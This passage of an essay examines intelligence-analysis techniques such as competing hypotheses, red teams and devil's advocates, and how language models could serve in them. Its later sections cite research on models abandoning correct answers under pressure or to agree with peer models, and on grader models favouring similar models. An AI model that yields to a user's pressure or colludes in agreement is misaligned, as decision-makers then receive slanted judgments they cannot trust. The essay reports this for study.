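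Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios instead, which gives 6 × 3 × 1 ÷ 2 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1 for rockets. An analyst who initially thought the two uses equally likely should put rockets at about 86%. One who initially thought centrifuges four times as likely, because she believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, should put rockets at 60%. ACH has no step for taking these starting beliefs into account.

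The two methods differ here mainly because of the top row. Tubes of exactly the rocket's size don't contradict the centrifuge hypothesis, since Iraq might have made them work as rotors, so they add nothing to the count. But their size would be quite a coincidence if Iraq had wanted rotors. Heuer knew the count was rough and suggested that analysts could instead ask how probable each item would be if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who multiplied those probabilities would be using Bayes' rule.

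Multiplication also has a weakness, because it assumes that each item adds new information. Anyone who copies a rocket casing will copy both its diameter and its wall thickness, so 18 to 1 is probably too high for the top two rows combined.

Heuer's sensitivity check would have been useful in this case. The row about tolerances relied on Army specialists' claim that rockets didn't need such precision, and the Silberman-Robb commission later criticised the specialists for getting a question in their own field wrong. Without that row, the rocket hypothesis has no inconsistencies and the other hypothesis has one, and Bayes' rule favours rockets by 12 to 1.

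Suppose the analyst knows that her leaders expect to find a nuclear programme, and she shades each of the five ratios towards centrifuges by a factor of 1.5. The match with the rocket's size now favours rockets by 4:1 instead of 6:1, and the thick walls by 2:1 instead of 3:1. The alloy, which was neutral, now favours centrifuges by 1.5:1. The fine tolerances now favour centrifuges by 3:1, and the front companies by 2.25:1. A reviewer would probably accept any one of these changes. Together, though, the changes multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which turns odds of 6:1 for rockets into about 1.3:1 for centrifuges. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability of centrifuges rises from 14% to 56%.

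Removing weak evidence would offer only a little protection. An unbiased analyst would drop the alloy, but one who had slanted their rating of it would think it distinguished between the hypotheses and keep it. Pillar describes politicisation in much the same way, with slight preferences tipping close judgments. A matrix could even make the problem harder to see, because a calculation now supports the slanted answer.

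### What happened when analysts used it

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the American government's handbook calls ACH highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence for this. A 2004 law, passed after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, had already made structured techniques mandatory in American intelligence.

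*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative trial, in which 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation worked on a problem that had a correct answer. They had been in the job for an average of 14 months. A random half had just completed half a day of training in ACH and were told to use it. The others learned ACH only afterwards and could work however they liked.

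In the problem, a government has captured a random inhabitant of an invented region and wants to know which of four tribes he belongs to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve traits (such as speaking a particular language) were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belongs to the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

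Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. The ACH group did better on some of the intermediate steps. Fifteen of them tested how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with one in the other group, and 20 considered how well the clues distinguished between hypotheses, compared with eight. But only five followed the core of the method by judging on inconsistent evidence alone. Only three used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the analysts without ACH. Nine of the ACH group reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

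The 2018 paper examines the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave, so the two papers describe one trial. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

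ACH users rated the usefulness of each clue much better than the others did. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the others. Yet within the ACH group, those who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than those who didn't. The training seems to have helped analysts recognise which evidence mattered but not combine it into an answer.

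Simple arithmetic applied to the analysts' answers afterwards helped more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and averaging the answers of just two or three gave most of that additional gain.

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches on a more realistic problem, a scenario adapted from real intelligence about Iraq's weapons. She looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and for effects of the order in which reports arrived. ACH made no statistically significant difference to how many participants showed either. Their judgments of how credible the information was depended most on the possibility that a source was lying. By her calculation,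 the study had a 78% chance of detecting a large benefit but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized one, so ACH could have helped somewhat without the study detecting it.

Other evidence is mixed. A 2000 study by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches (cited in Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Lehner and Adelman's study of 24 people, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, also used a complicated, realistic task. According to Dhami and colleagues, it found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no analytic experience but not in those with some, partly because the experienced ones were less biased to begin with. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants leaned towards evidence of innocence with or without ACH, and they seem not to have applied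 the method properly.

### Too little training, or too neat a problem

Defenders of ACH can fairly say that half a day is very little training, and that most of the British analysts didn't do what the method requires. Better training can work. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues report success with most of the national risk analysts in one European country, though they taught the analysts about bias in general and didn't test ACH.

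But more training may not make analysts follow Heuer's rules. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also note that the British defence ministry's handbook changes the method. In its version, analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. People who believe they are using ACH may therefore be doing quite different things.

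Following the rules perfectly would not have solved the tribe problem either. Suppose an analyst consistently marks a clue as inconsistent (−1) when only 25% of a tribe would fit it, and as highly inconsistent (−2) when only 10% would. With the published figures, all four tribes score −7. This tie probably helps explain why 20 of the 25 ACH users ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with three of the 16 others whose rankings the researchers could check.

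Defenders can also draw a better argument from the figures. Without the population shares, the twelve clues slightly favour Acanda over Conda (36% to 33%). Conda comes out ahead only because it has six times as many members. Analysts therefore had to use the population shares to correctly rank Conda first, and few intelligence questions come with such figures. Starting beliefs still matter in real cases, as the tubes show, but analysts have to argue over what those beliefs should be.

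Another complaint is that the problem was too neat. It supplied all the hypotheses and exact, truthful evidence, whereas Heuer wanted to help people think of hypotheses they would have missed and keep track of confusing evidence. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with murky evidence if it doesn't help with clear evidence. That is reasonable as far as weighing evidence goes, but it doesn't cover the search for hypotheses, which their experiment hardly tested. Whitesmith's scenario addresses the complaint about realism more directly, and ACH made no detectable difference there.

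These experiments also leave out pressure from above. No participant in the tribe problem had a superior who wanted them to conclude that the man was a Dengo. ACH might be more useful against politicisation than against honest error, because it leaves a written record. An official who wants a different conclusion would have to say which rating is wrong or which item is missing, and other analysts could then dispute it. This argument is untested, but a trial could easily test it.

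### What a machine changes

Software removes some of the difficulties that the trials found. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied a scoring rule consistently across all the evidence, but a program can apply one to every cell. A program can also multiply likelihood ratios as easily as it counts inconsistencies, so an agency that automates ACH has no good reason to keep counting inconsistencies. A matrix for the border question with seven hypotheses and forty reports has 280 cells. Filling them would take an analyst days of tedious work, but a model can fill them all repeatedly in an afternoon.

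A human analyst can't forget her boss's opinion while she fills in a cell, but the model can work from a prompt that leaves out both the analyst's opinion and the office's view that it's a bluff. Each prompt can contain just one report and one hypothesis.

Her opinion can still affect the matrix before the rating starts. If she lists only "invasion" and "bluff", the matrix can't favour a limited raid to seize one town. If she or an assistant has left out the two reports about blood supplies, they can't count against the bluff hypothesis. The evidence can also contain opinions. A report that begins "consistent with the state's strategy of intimidation" already includes a rating, which a model may well copy.

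Smaller biases also matter in large matrices. Five ratings had to be off by a factor of 1.5 each to reverse the conclusion about the tubes. With forty reports, biasing each ratio by 5% in the same direction has nearly the same effect, since 1.05⁴⁰ is about 7. No reviewer would notice a 5% difference in one cell. Running the matrix a hundred times wouldn't reveal it either, because averaging removes random variation but leaves any bias the runs share. The British analysts gained from averaging partly because different people made different mistakes.

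A paired-prompt test, which changes only the user's stated view, could detect the slant, and running it on each cell of the matrix would also show where the slant comes from. If the user's view had no effect, each ratio would be about as likely to move away from that view as towards it, and all five ratios in the tubes matrix would move towards it by chance about once in 32 tests. An agency could learn more from the pattern of shifts across the ratios than from a single shift in the final probability.

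### Trials with language models

There is little direct evidence on how well language models carry out ACH. In an early attempt described in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, researchers gave ChatGPT Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They found that its output was superficial without careful prompting. According to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a set of notes on a personal website, Scott Roberts found in 2025 that a single prompt doesn't work, because the model must produce its hypotheses before it can rate how well the evidence fits them. His version uses a series of separate queries, which also makes it easier to keep the user's view out of the rating step.

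Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest trial, reported in *Before the Action*. They took 988 cases from fields such as finance, computer failures and accident investigation, removed the experts' conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. The models answered once directly and once with a choice of 12 structured techniques from intelligence work, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings. Without the techniques, the models' ratings spanned about 360 points.

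With the techniques, one model (Kimi K2.5) gained 88 points and another (Claude Opus 4.6) lost nearly 60. A model's initial strength barely predicted whether its score would rise or fall. Zhong and colleagues also observed that the techniques could shrink the set of candidate hypotheses, the opposite of what Heuer intended. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of ACH, and it measured how good the hypotheses looked to a judge, not whether they were true. Still, the results give an agency good reason to test its own model with and without ACH before requiring it.

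*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. The models ran experiments to find the fault. In 91% of the sessions where experiments could separate rival explanations, the models obtained a result that did so, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

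To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete records of 43 investigations. When the record also listed two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment, the models chose the correct fault 88 to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they were correct 51 to 74% of the time. Filling in an ACH matrix also requires working out predictions, because each rating depends on what one would expect to see if the hypothesis were true.

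The models were also bad at recognising evidence that didn't favour one hypothesis over another. When two faults predicted almost the same reading, they correctly called the result uninformative only 30 to 53% of the time, and usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer. In the tubes matrix, this would be like finding a reason why the alloy pointed to centrifuges. All seven models are older than the best now available, and because the genes were invented, they couldn't use what they already knew. They might do better on armies and ministries, which their training data covers at length. But nobody has a simulator that shows what a foreign leader would do under each hypothesis, so mistakes there would be much harder to catch.

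Other evidence is more favourable. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT rate from 0 to 10 how consistent pairs of statements were, including statements about whether a downed aircraft had been attacking or was a commercial flight. It reports that some models can now judge the consistency of a whole set of statements better than people can. ACH needs more than logical consistency, though. The size of Iraq's tubes was consistent with both uses but was still the best evidence for one of them. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot got some of their highest marks for analysing alternatives but struggled to describe how credible sources were and to separate facts from assumptions. An analyst has to do both before deciding how much a piece of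 evidence should count.

These results suggest dividing the work differently. Specialists could write down what each hypothesis predicts before they read the new reports, and the model could then compare the reports with the predictions, which models do well. Writing the predictions first would also make it harder for anyone to adjust them later to fit a convenient answer. The specialists' opinions could still influence the predictions, so it would help to have people who favour different hypotheses write them.

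### The "Chief Skeptic"

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, want to build ACH into an AI adviser for leaders. *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes their "Chief Skeptic", which would make leaders consider rival hypotheses, require numerical probabilities and disagree when necessary. They report no test of it, but they claim it would have "systematically dismantled" the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by forcing policymakers to consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. They think a bluff explained the lack of concrete evidence far better than actual weapons did.

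They are right that the question needed asking, and a routine that starts with a long list of hypotheses might well have included a bluff. But the dispute over the tubes shows that listing the right hypothesis isn't enough. The agencies had argued for more than a year before the October 2002 estimate about whether the tubes were for rockets, and most of them still concluded that they were for centrifuges.

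The lack of concrete evidence was also weaker support for a bluff than Woolley and McConnell suggest. With no inspectors in the country, well-hidden weapons would have left little trace. Suppose the agencies had a 70% chance of finding nothing conclusive if Iraq was hiding weapons, and a 100% chance if it had none. Finding nothing conclusive would then favour "no weapons" by only about 1.4 to 1. Heuer makes the same point in his warning about deception, so a Skeptic that followed his method properly would have kept hidden weapons on its list of hypotheses.

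The calculation changed after inspectors returned in November 2002. If each visit to a promising site had a 10% chance of finding hidden weapons, twenty visits that found nothing would favour "no weapons" by about 8 to 1. The true figure would be lower, because a government that can hide weapons from one visit can probably hide them from the next. Even so, a new matrix early in 2003 would have been much more likely to change minds than one made for the estimate, although by then the president had publicly committed himself.

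A Skeptic would have worked from the same files as everyone else, including Curveball's invented stories, which a matrix would have rated as strong evidence against "no weapons". It might have helped most with Heuer's sensitivity check. A program that removed each source in turn and recalculated the result would have made it obvious that much of the case for biological weapons depended on one man, Curveball. German intelligence controlled him, and the Americans had little direct access to him.

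Woolley and McConnell call their proposed adviser "incorruptible", but no current language model is. Somebody would write the adviser's system prompt and choose the files it could search, and an official who disliked its answers could have either changed. A leader who argued with it would also be applying the kind of pressure that leads models to abandon correct answers. Running the matrix before the leader gives his view, and storing the original ratings where his staff can't edit them, would provide some protection. If he then wanted the tubes rated differently, he would have to persuade an analyst who could see the first version.

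## Red teams and devil's advocates

An analyst who fills in an ACH matrix still has to find her own mistakes, so intelligence agencies have also had other people look for them. In the border case, a red team might play the state's generals and ask what they could achieve with forty thousand troops. A devil's advocate would argue against whatever the office had concluded, so if it had concluded that the state was bluffing, he would make the best case for an invasion, whether or not he believed it. A rival team would get the same forty reports as the office and write its own assessment. Agencies often call all three methods red teams, but the methods have gone wrong in different ways.

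### Israel's review unit

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies mass on the front lines in unprecedented strength, but took this for an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), traced the mistake largely to a fixed belief, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. On 5 October military intelligence still rated war as "low probability". Its director, Eliyahu Zeira, changed his mind at about 4:30 the next morning and warned that the attack would come at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m.

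Every intelligence service relies on working assumptions, and the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that such assumptions are natural and sometimes turn out wrong. That fairly defends forming the belief, but the commission complained that the belief had become obsolete and that Zeira's confidence in it kept him from taking further steps that might have revealed more.

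The day before the war, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria for Israeli military intelligence disagreed with the branch's assessments. They thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the assessments didn't know this. No other Israeli agency produced assessments, so the leaders had nothing to compare the branch's with.

After the war, Israel gave its foreign and domestic intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, their own analysts. Military intelligence also set up a review unit in 1974. According to Al Majalla, the unit's task is to check and contradict other branches' assessments. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

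The unit correctly argued, against naval intelligence, that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles that could hit ships. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, one of them struck an Israeli warship whose anti-missile system was off, killing four people. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* lists this among the cases in which the unit's opinion made an impact, but the warning evidently did not change the ship's defences.

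By 2023 the devil's advocate unit in Israeli military intelligence consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). *7 October* (Bar, 2024) adds that the army had lowered the rank of the unit's commander. Israeli leaders then believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet there and could not mount a large attack. The unit's head challenged this belief four times that September. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on the 21st and the 26th, gave a speech at an intelligence meeting on the 26th, and argued his case before the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before Hamas attacked.

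His account comes from a letter he wrote in December, which The Times of Israel reported in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had an interest in showing that he had given a warning, but so many people received the notes that a false claim would have been easy to expose. He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. That could have meant rockets, which Israel expected. The best evidence that Hamas could do much more came from other people, including border sentries and a signals sergeant who had reported its rehearsals. A leader who accepted the unit's argument about Hamas's intentions might still have been unprepared for thousands of men crossing the fence.

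Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger unit would have persuaded anyone. They note that the belief in a quiet Hamas also suited the leaders' political and strategic goals, which brings the case close to politicisation. An official critic can present leaders with an unwelcome argument, but this unit could not make them respond to it.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders write competing assessments of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, retired officers and other prominent figures, had proposed the exercise and thought the official estimates underrated the Soviet build-up. William Colby, the CIA's director, turned the proposal down in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it. Three outside groups, together known as Team B, worked from the same data as the agencies' analysts, known as Team A.

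Two of the groups studied narrow technical questions about air defences and missile accuracy. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that these groups made a constructive contribution, with give and take on both sides. The third and best-known group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, had to work out what the Soviet leaders wanted.

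In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls asking officials whether his group should judge between competing views or advocate one. They told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. He took two members from the CIA's list of candidates and proposed the others himself. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had long taken a darker view of the Soviets than the CIA had. The group concluded that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war.

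The Senate committee judged that the choice of members had settled the outcome in advance. It also blamed the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate eminent and articulate opponents. Gary Hart, a Democratic senator, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

Some of the group's forecasts were badly wrong. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). It also suspected them of developing a new kind of submarine technology, and when it found no evidence, it concluded that they might already have deployed it. That reasoning made the suspicion impossible to disprove. The Center for American Progress' *It's Time to Bench Team B*, a critical commentary, adds that a 1989 CIA review found the agency had substantially overestimated the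 Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. So the official estimates were already too alarming when Pipes's group attacked them as too soft.

Team B's defenders have a better case about the years before that. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, pointed out that the estimates had wrongly predicted first that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that they would not far exceed it. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the group's criticism that analysts looked at each Soviet weapon in isolation. But a panel can still overcorrect for the next ten years, even if it is right that a service erred in one direction for the past ten.

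Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat who sided with Pipes, thought the complaint about membership missed the point. The board wanted to know whether the same data could support a different conclusion, so it made sense to pick people who doubted the official one. He was right about that. Such a panel can find arguments that the analysts overlooked, but its verdict adds very little because anyone could have predicted it from the list of members. Bush could have learned more by also commissioning a panel that thought the estimates too alarming, and comparing how far each had to stretch the evidence.

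### Playing the adversary

Pipes also accused the CIA's analysts of mirror-imaging, which means asking what they would do in the adversary's position instead of what the adversary, with his own history and doctrine, would do. A red team that takes the adversary's part is supposed to prevent this. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, writes that CIA analysts used this approach during the Vietnam War in a report for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara on the Vietnamese communists' will to persist. They concluded correctly that the American effort then planned was unlikely to break that will.

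Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, the CIA's director, set up a "red cell" to think unconventionally. The Red Cell wrote papers meant to provoke thought, without claiming to give the agency's considered view. One early paper, "The View from Usama's Cave", looked at the conflict from Osama bin Laden's point of view. Others explored unlikely events. Report number 107, from the week before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, discussed how to exploit the idea of exile for Saddam Hussein. By then the cell had averaged more than one paper a week.

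Marchio calls the Red Cell a success but does not name a judgment it changed. The Red Cell already existed when the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, and in 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission was still asking for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". The commission added that such groups should not argue only for a harder line, as Team B had. Calling a paper a provocation probably makes it easier to publish, but it also gives a busy reader an excuse to skip it.

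Hanauer and Connell suggest that an Israeli red team in 2023 could have played Hamas's leaders and asked whether a ruinous Israeli response might serve their cause. The team could also have played through "Jericho Wall", a Hamas attack plan that Israel had captured and that officers dismissed as beyond the group's abilities. This kind of exercise has an advantage over simply arguing against the prevailing view, because it produces specific signs to look for, such as fighters practising the plan's opening moves.

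### Why listeners discount an assigned critic

After the 1973 war, which had surprised the CIA too, Colby wanted a permanent devil's advocate in American intelligence. His staff spent most of 1974 interviewing senior officials, most of whom disliked the idea. Some said that an advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone, including him, knows he is playing a role. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a dissent that nobody held. The staff noticed that managers preferred the versions of the proposal least likely to have any effect. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

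Psychologists later tested the complaint about role-playing. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared small groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone argued the same position on instruction. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas from the others than any of three kinds of devil's advocate did. In one of the three, the group knew that the devil's advocate held the view she had been told to argue, so the instruction seems to have weakened even an honest argument. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think up more reasons for what they already believed.

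In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, others were split, and some used a devil's advocate. Groups usually look for information that supports their first preference. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

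Assigned criticism still appears to be better than none. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory studies and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged advice. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because she compared assigned critics with sincere ones rather than with no critic. Nearly all of this research used students or managers working on invented problems, and none of the groups included a president.

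Listeners are partly right to discount a devil's advocate's objections. Suppose an analyst who says what she believes objects to a forecast of peace 60% of the time when war is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. Her objection is six times as likely before a war, so by Bayes' rule it should raise a 5% estimate of war to about 24%. A devil's advocate objects every time, so his objection alone should leave the estimate at 5%. But listeners go wrong when they also discount his evidence, because a report that Hezbollah has anti-ship missiles is equally informative whoever draws attention to it.

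### Language models as critics and debaters

A language model can play any of these roles. Researchers have mostly tested it as a devil's advocate in small groups and as a debater in front of a judge.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI system's recommendation and added a second model as a critic. They found some evidence that groups were better at judging when to rely on the recommendation if the critic argued against it, rather than against the majority's opinion. Such a critic would suit an office whose AI assistant has drafted the key judgments, but it would help less where the leader has already made up his mind.

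*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Soohwan Lee, Seoyeong Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to those in a leader's office, using 12 groups of three senior members and one junior. When a model supplied counterarguments, members described a more flexible atmosphere and were more satisfied with the process and the result, especially the junior members. The study was small, with 48 participants, and satisfaction is an awkward measure here because people can also be satisfied with a critic that has no effect on their decision.

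In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. A leader who hasn't read the underlying intelligence reports is in a similar position to these judges. But the stories contained the answers, and software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Reports about a foreign government's intentions may not contain the answer, and even a genuine quotation may come from a source who is lying.

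In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on people who already held opinions. On claims about COVID-19, debate improved the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs by about 15% compared with advice from a single AI, but the gain was only about 5% for sceptics, who were more often mistaken at the start. The smaller gain for sceptics is discouraging if the person judging the debate is a president who has publicly committed to a position.

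Debate among models with no human judge has a weaker record. *Debate or Vote* (Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li, 2025) found that most of the improvement attributed to debate on seven tests came from polling several models and taking the majority answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield, 2025) found that discussion could lower accuracy because models gave up correct answers to agree with their peers. If an agency lets its AI agents talk until they agree, the result may be groupthink.

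### Objecting on instruction

When a model criticises an assessment because its system prompt tells it to, it is following instructions, just as it would be if told to praise the assessment. It will find fault with a sound judgment as readily as with a bad one. This is consistent with earlier experiments, in which a model told not to flatter its user began to favour the other side in a dispute.

An agency can test how well the critic's objections separate wrong assessments from right ones by giving it old, unpublished assessments of both kinds and counting how often it calls each kind seriously flawed. Suppose it does so for 90% of the wrong assessments and 80% of the right ones. A reader who put the chance of error at 20% should then raise it only to about 22% when the critic objects. If the figures are 60% and 20%, the reader should raise it to about 43%. Without such a test, readers should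 ignore how severe the criticism sounds and check its particulars, such as a report that the draft left out. Checking is much faster if the critic has to quote the passage it relies on.

It may be better to look for disagreement before assigning it. The agency could give the border reports to several models without telling any of them what the office thinks. If one model put the chance of invasion at 60% while the rest put it at 20%, its answer would carry some of the information that a sincere dissent does, because nobody had asked it to disagree. The office could then have that model argue for its estimate. Nobody seems to have tested whether human readers would also take it more seriously than an assigned critic.

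### Several models with the same mistake

This method only works if the models can disagree, but they make many of the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would have produced a match about a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had the most strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve, and that a model grading others gives higher marks to those that resemble it. A model may therefore be too lenient when it critiques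 a draft that a similar model wrote.

Suppose three AI advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a threat is a bluff, and the leader initially considers both answers equally likely. If the advisers' errors were independent and all three answered "bluff", the probability of a bluff would be about 93%. If they always made the same mistakes, it would still be 70%. Telling the leader that three separate systems agree will suggest a probability near 93%, when the real figure may be much closer to 70%.

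People share errors too. In 2023, Israeli officials from the prime minister down to the intelligence officer of the division guarding Gaza held the same mistaken belief about Hamas. But the sentries who spent their days watching the fence reached a different conclusion because they had seen different things. Giving one model only the satellite images and another only the intercepts would reproduce some of that difference in evidence, but it would not change habits of reasoning that the models learned from the same text. Those habits could include mirror-imaging if a model asked to play a foreign general draws mostly on what Americans have written about him.

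### The off switch, and what a machine critic adds

Israel weakened its review unit over decades, and former officers could see it happening. An AI critic can be weakened with one edit to its system prompt, and even a line asking for brief and constructive comments could soften its criticism. A staff officer who has seen the leader lose his temper at the critic might make that edit for him. An agency can make this harder by having a different office run the critic and by recording every change to its instructions, though a president could still stop reading what the critic writes.

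However, using a model as a critic takes very little staff time. A handful of Israelis had to question assessments of Iran, Hezbollah, the West Bank and Gaza, whereas a model could write a counter-case to every draft and revise it whenever a new report arrived. A model can also help protect people whose careers could suffer if they dissent. Hanauer and Connell report that in 2023 a senior commander threatened a border sentry with court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". A junior officer who shares a model's objection can raise it in a meeting without presenting it as her own. The gains among junior members in Lee and colleagues' groups suggest that this protection may be as valuable as the model's arguments.

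If a tireless AI critic attacks forty papers a day, readers will learn to skip its attacks, including the one that matters. In 1975, Colby's deputy, Samuel Wilson, offered him a compromise that would suit a machine quite well. He proposed appointing a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, made plainly controversial judgments, or would do serious harm if wrong. An agency could run its critic on every paper at almost no cost, keep the results for the analysts, and send a counter-case to the leader only when a paper met one of those conditions.

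## Analytic standards, stated probabilities and scored forecasts

Even after a critic has challenged a draft, someone has to decide whether it is fit to send and, later, whether it was right. The United States wrote rules for deciding what is fit to send after its intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. It has done much less to check whether analysts' judgments turned out to be right, although scoring forecasts against outcomes is probably the check that carries over best to an AI assistant.

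### The rules written after Iraq

The U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* created the post of director of national intelligence. One provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the director to appoint someone to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, "independent of political considerations", based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft. The appointee regularly reviews finished papers to check whether they describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The law bars the appointee from helping to produce any of the papers.

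The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and rewrote it in 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) repeats the law's general demands and adds nine tradecraft standards. Under the directive, judgments "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy". Analysts should say what might be wrong with a source, including its motives and the chance of deception. They should assess plausible alternatives and name the signs that would make each one more likely. They should also say whether a judgment has changed since the last paper and why, which makes it harder to shift towards a leader's view without saying so.

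The directive doesn't seem to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026, ODNI's public page, *IC Analytic Standards*, still listed June 2023 as the latest revision. But Congress changed the law around the directive in December 2025. Intelligence staff now get a yearly survey on analytic objectivity, and their annual training on the directive must be a separate course that covers how to report politicisation. The U.S. Code records that the same act ended the director's yearly briefing to Congress on the reviews of finished papers. The act also requires a list of every paper that drew a complaint. As a result, Congress may hear less about slanted papers that nobody complained about, though it will hear more about complaints.

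### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's estimators wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

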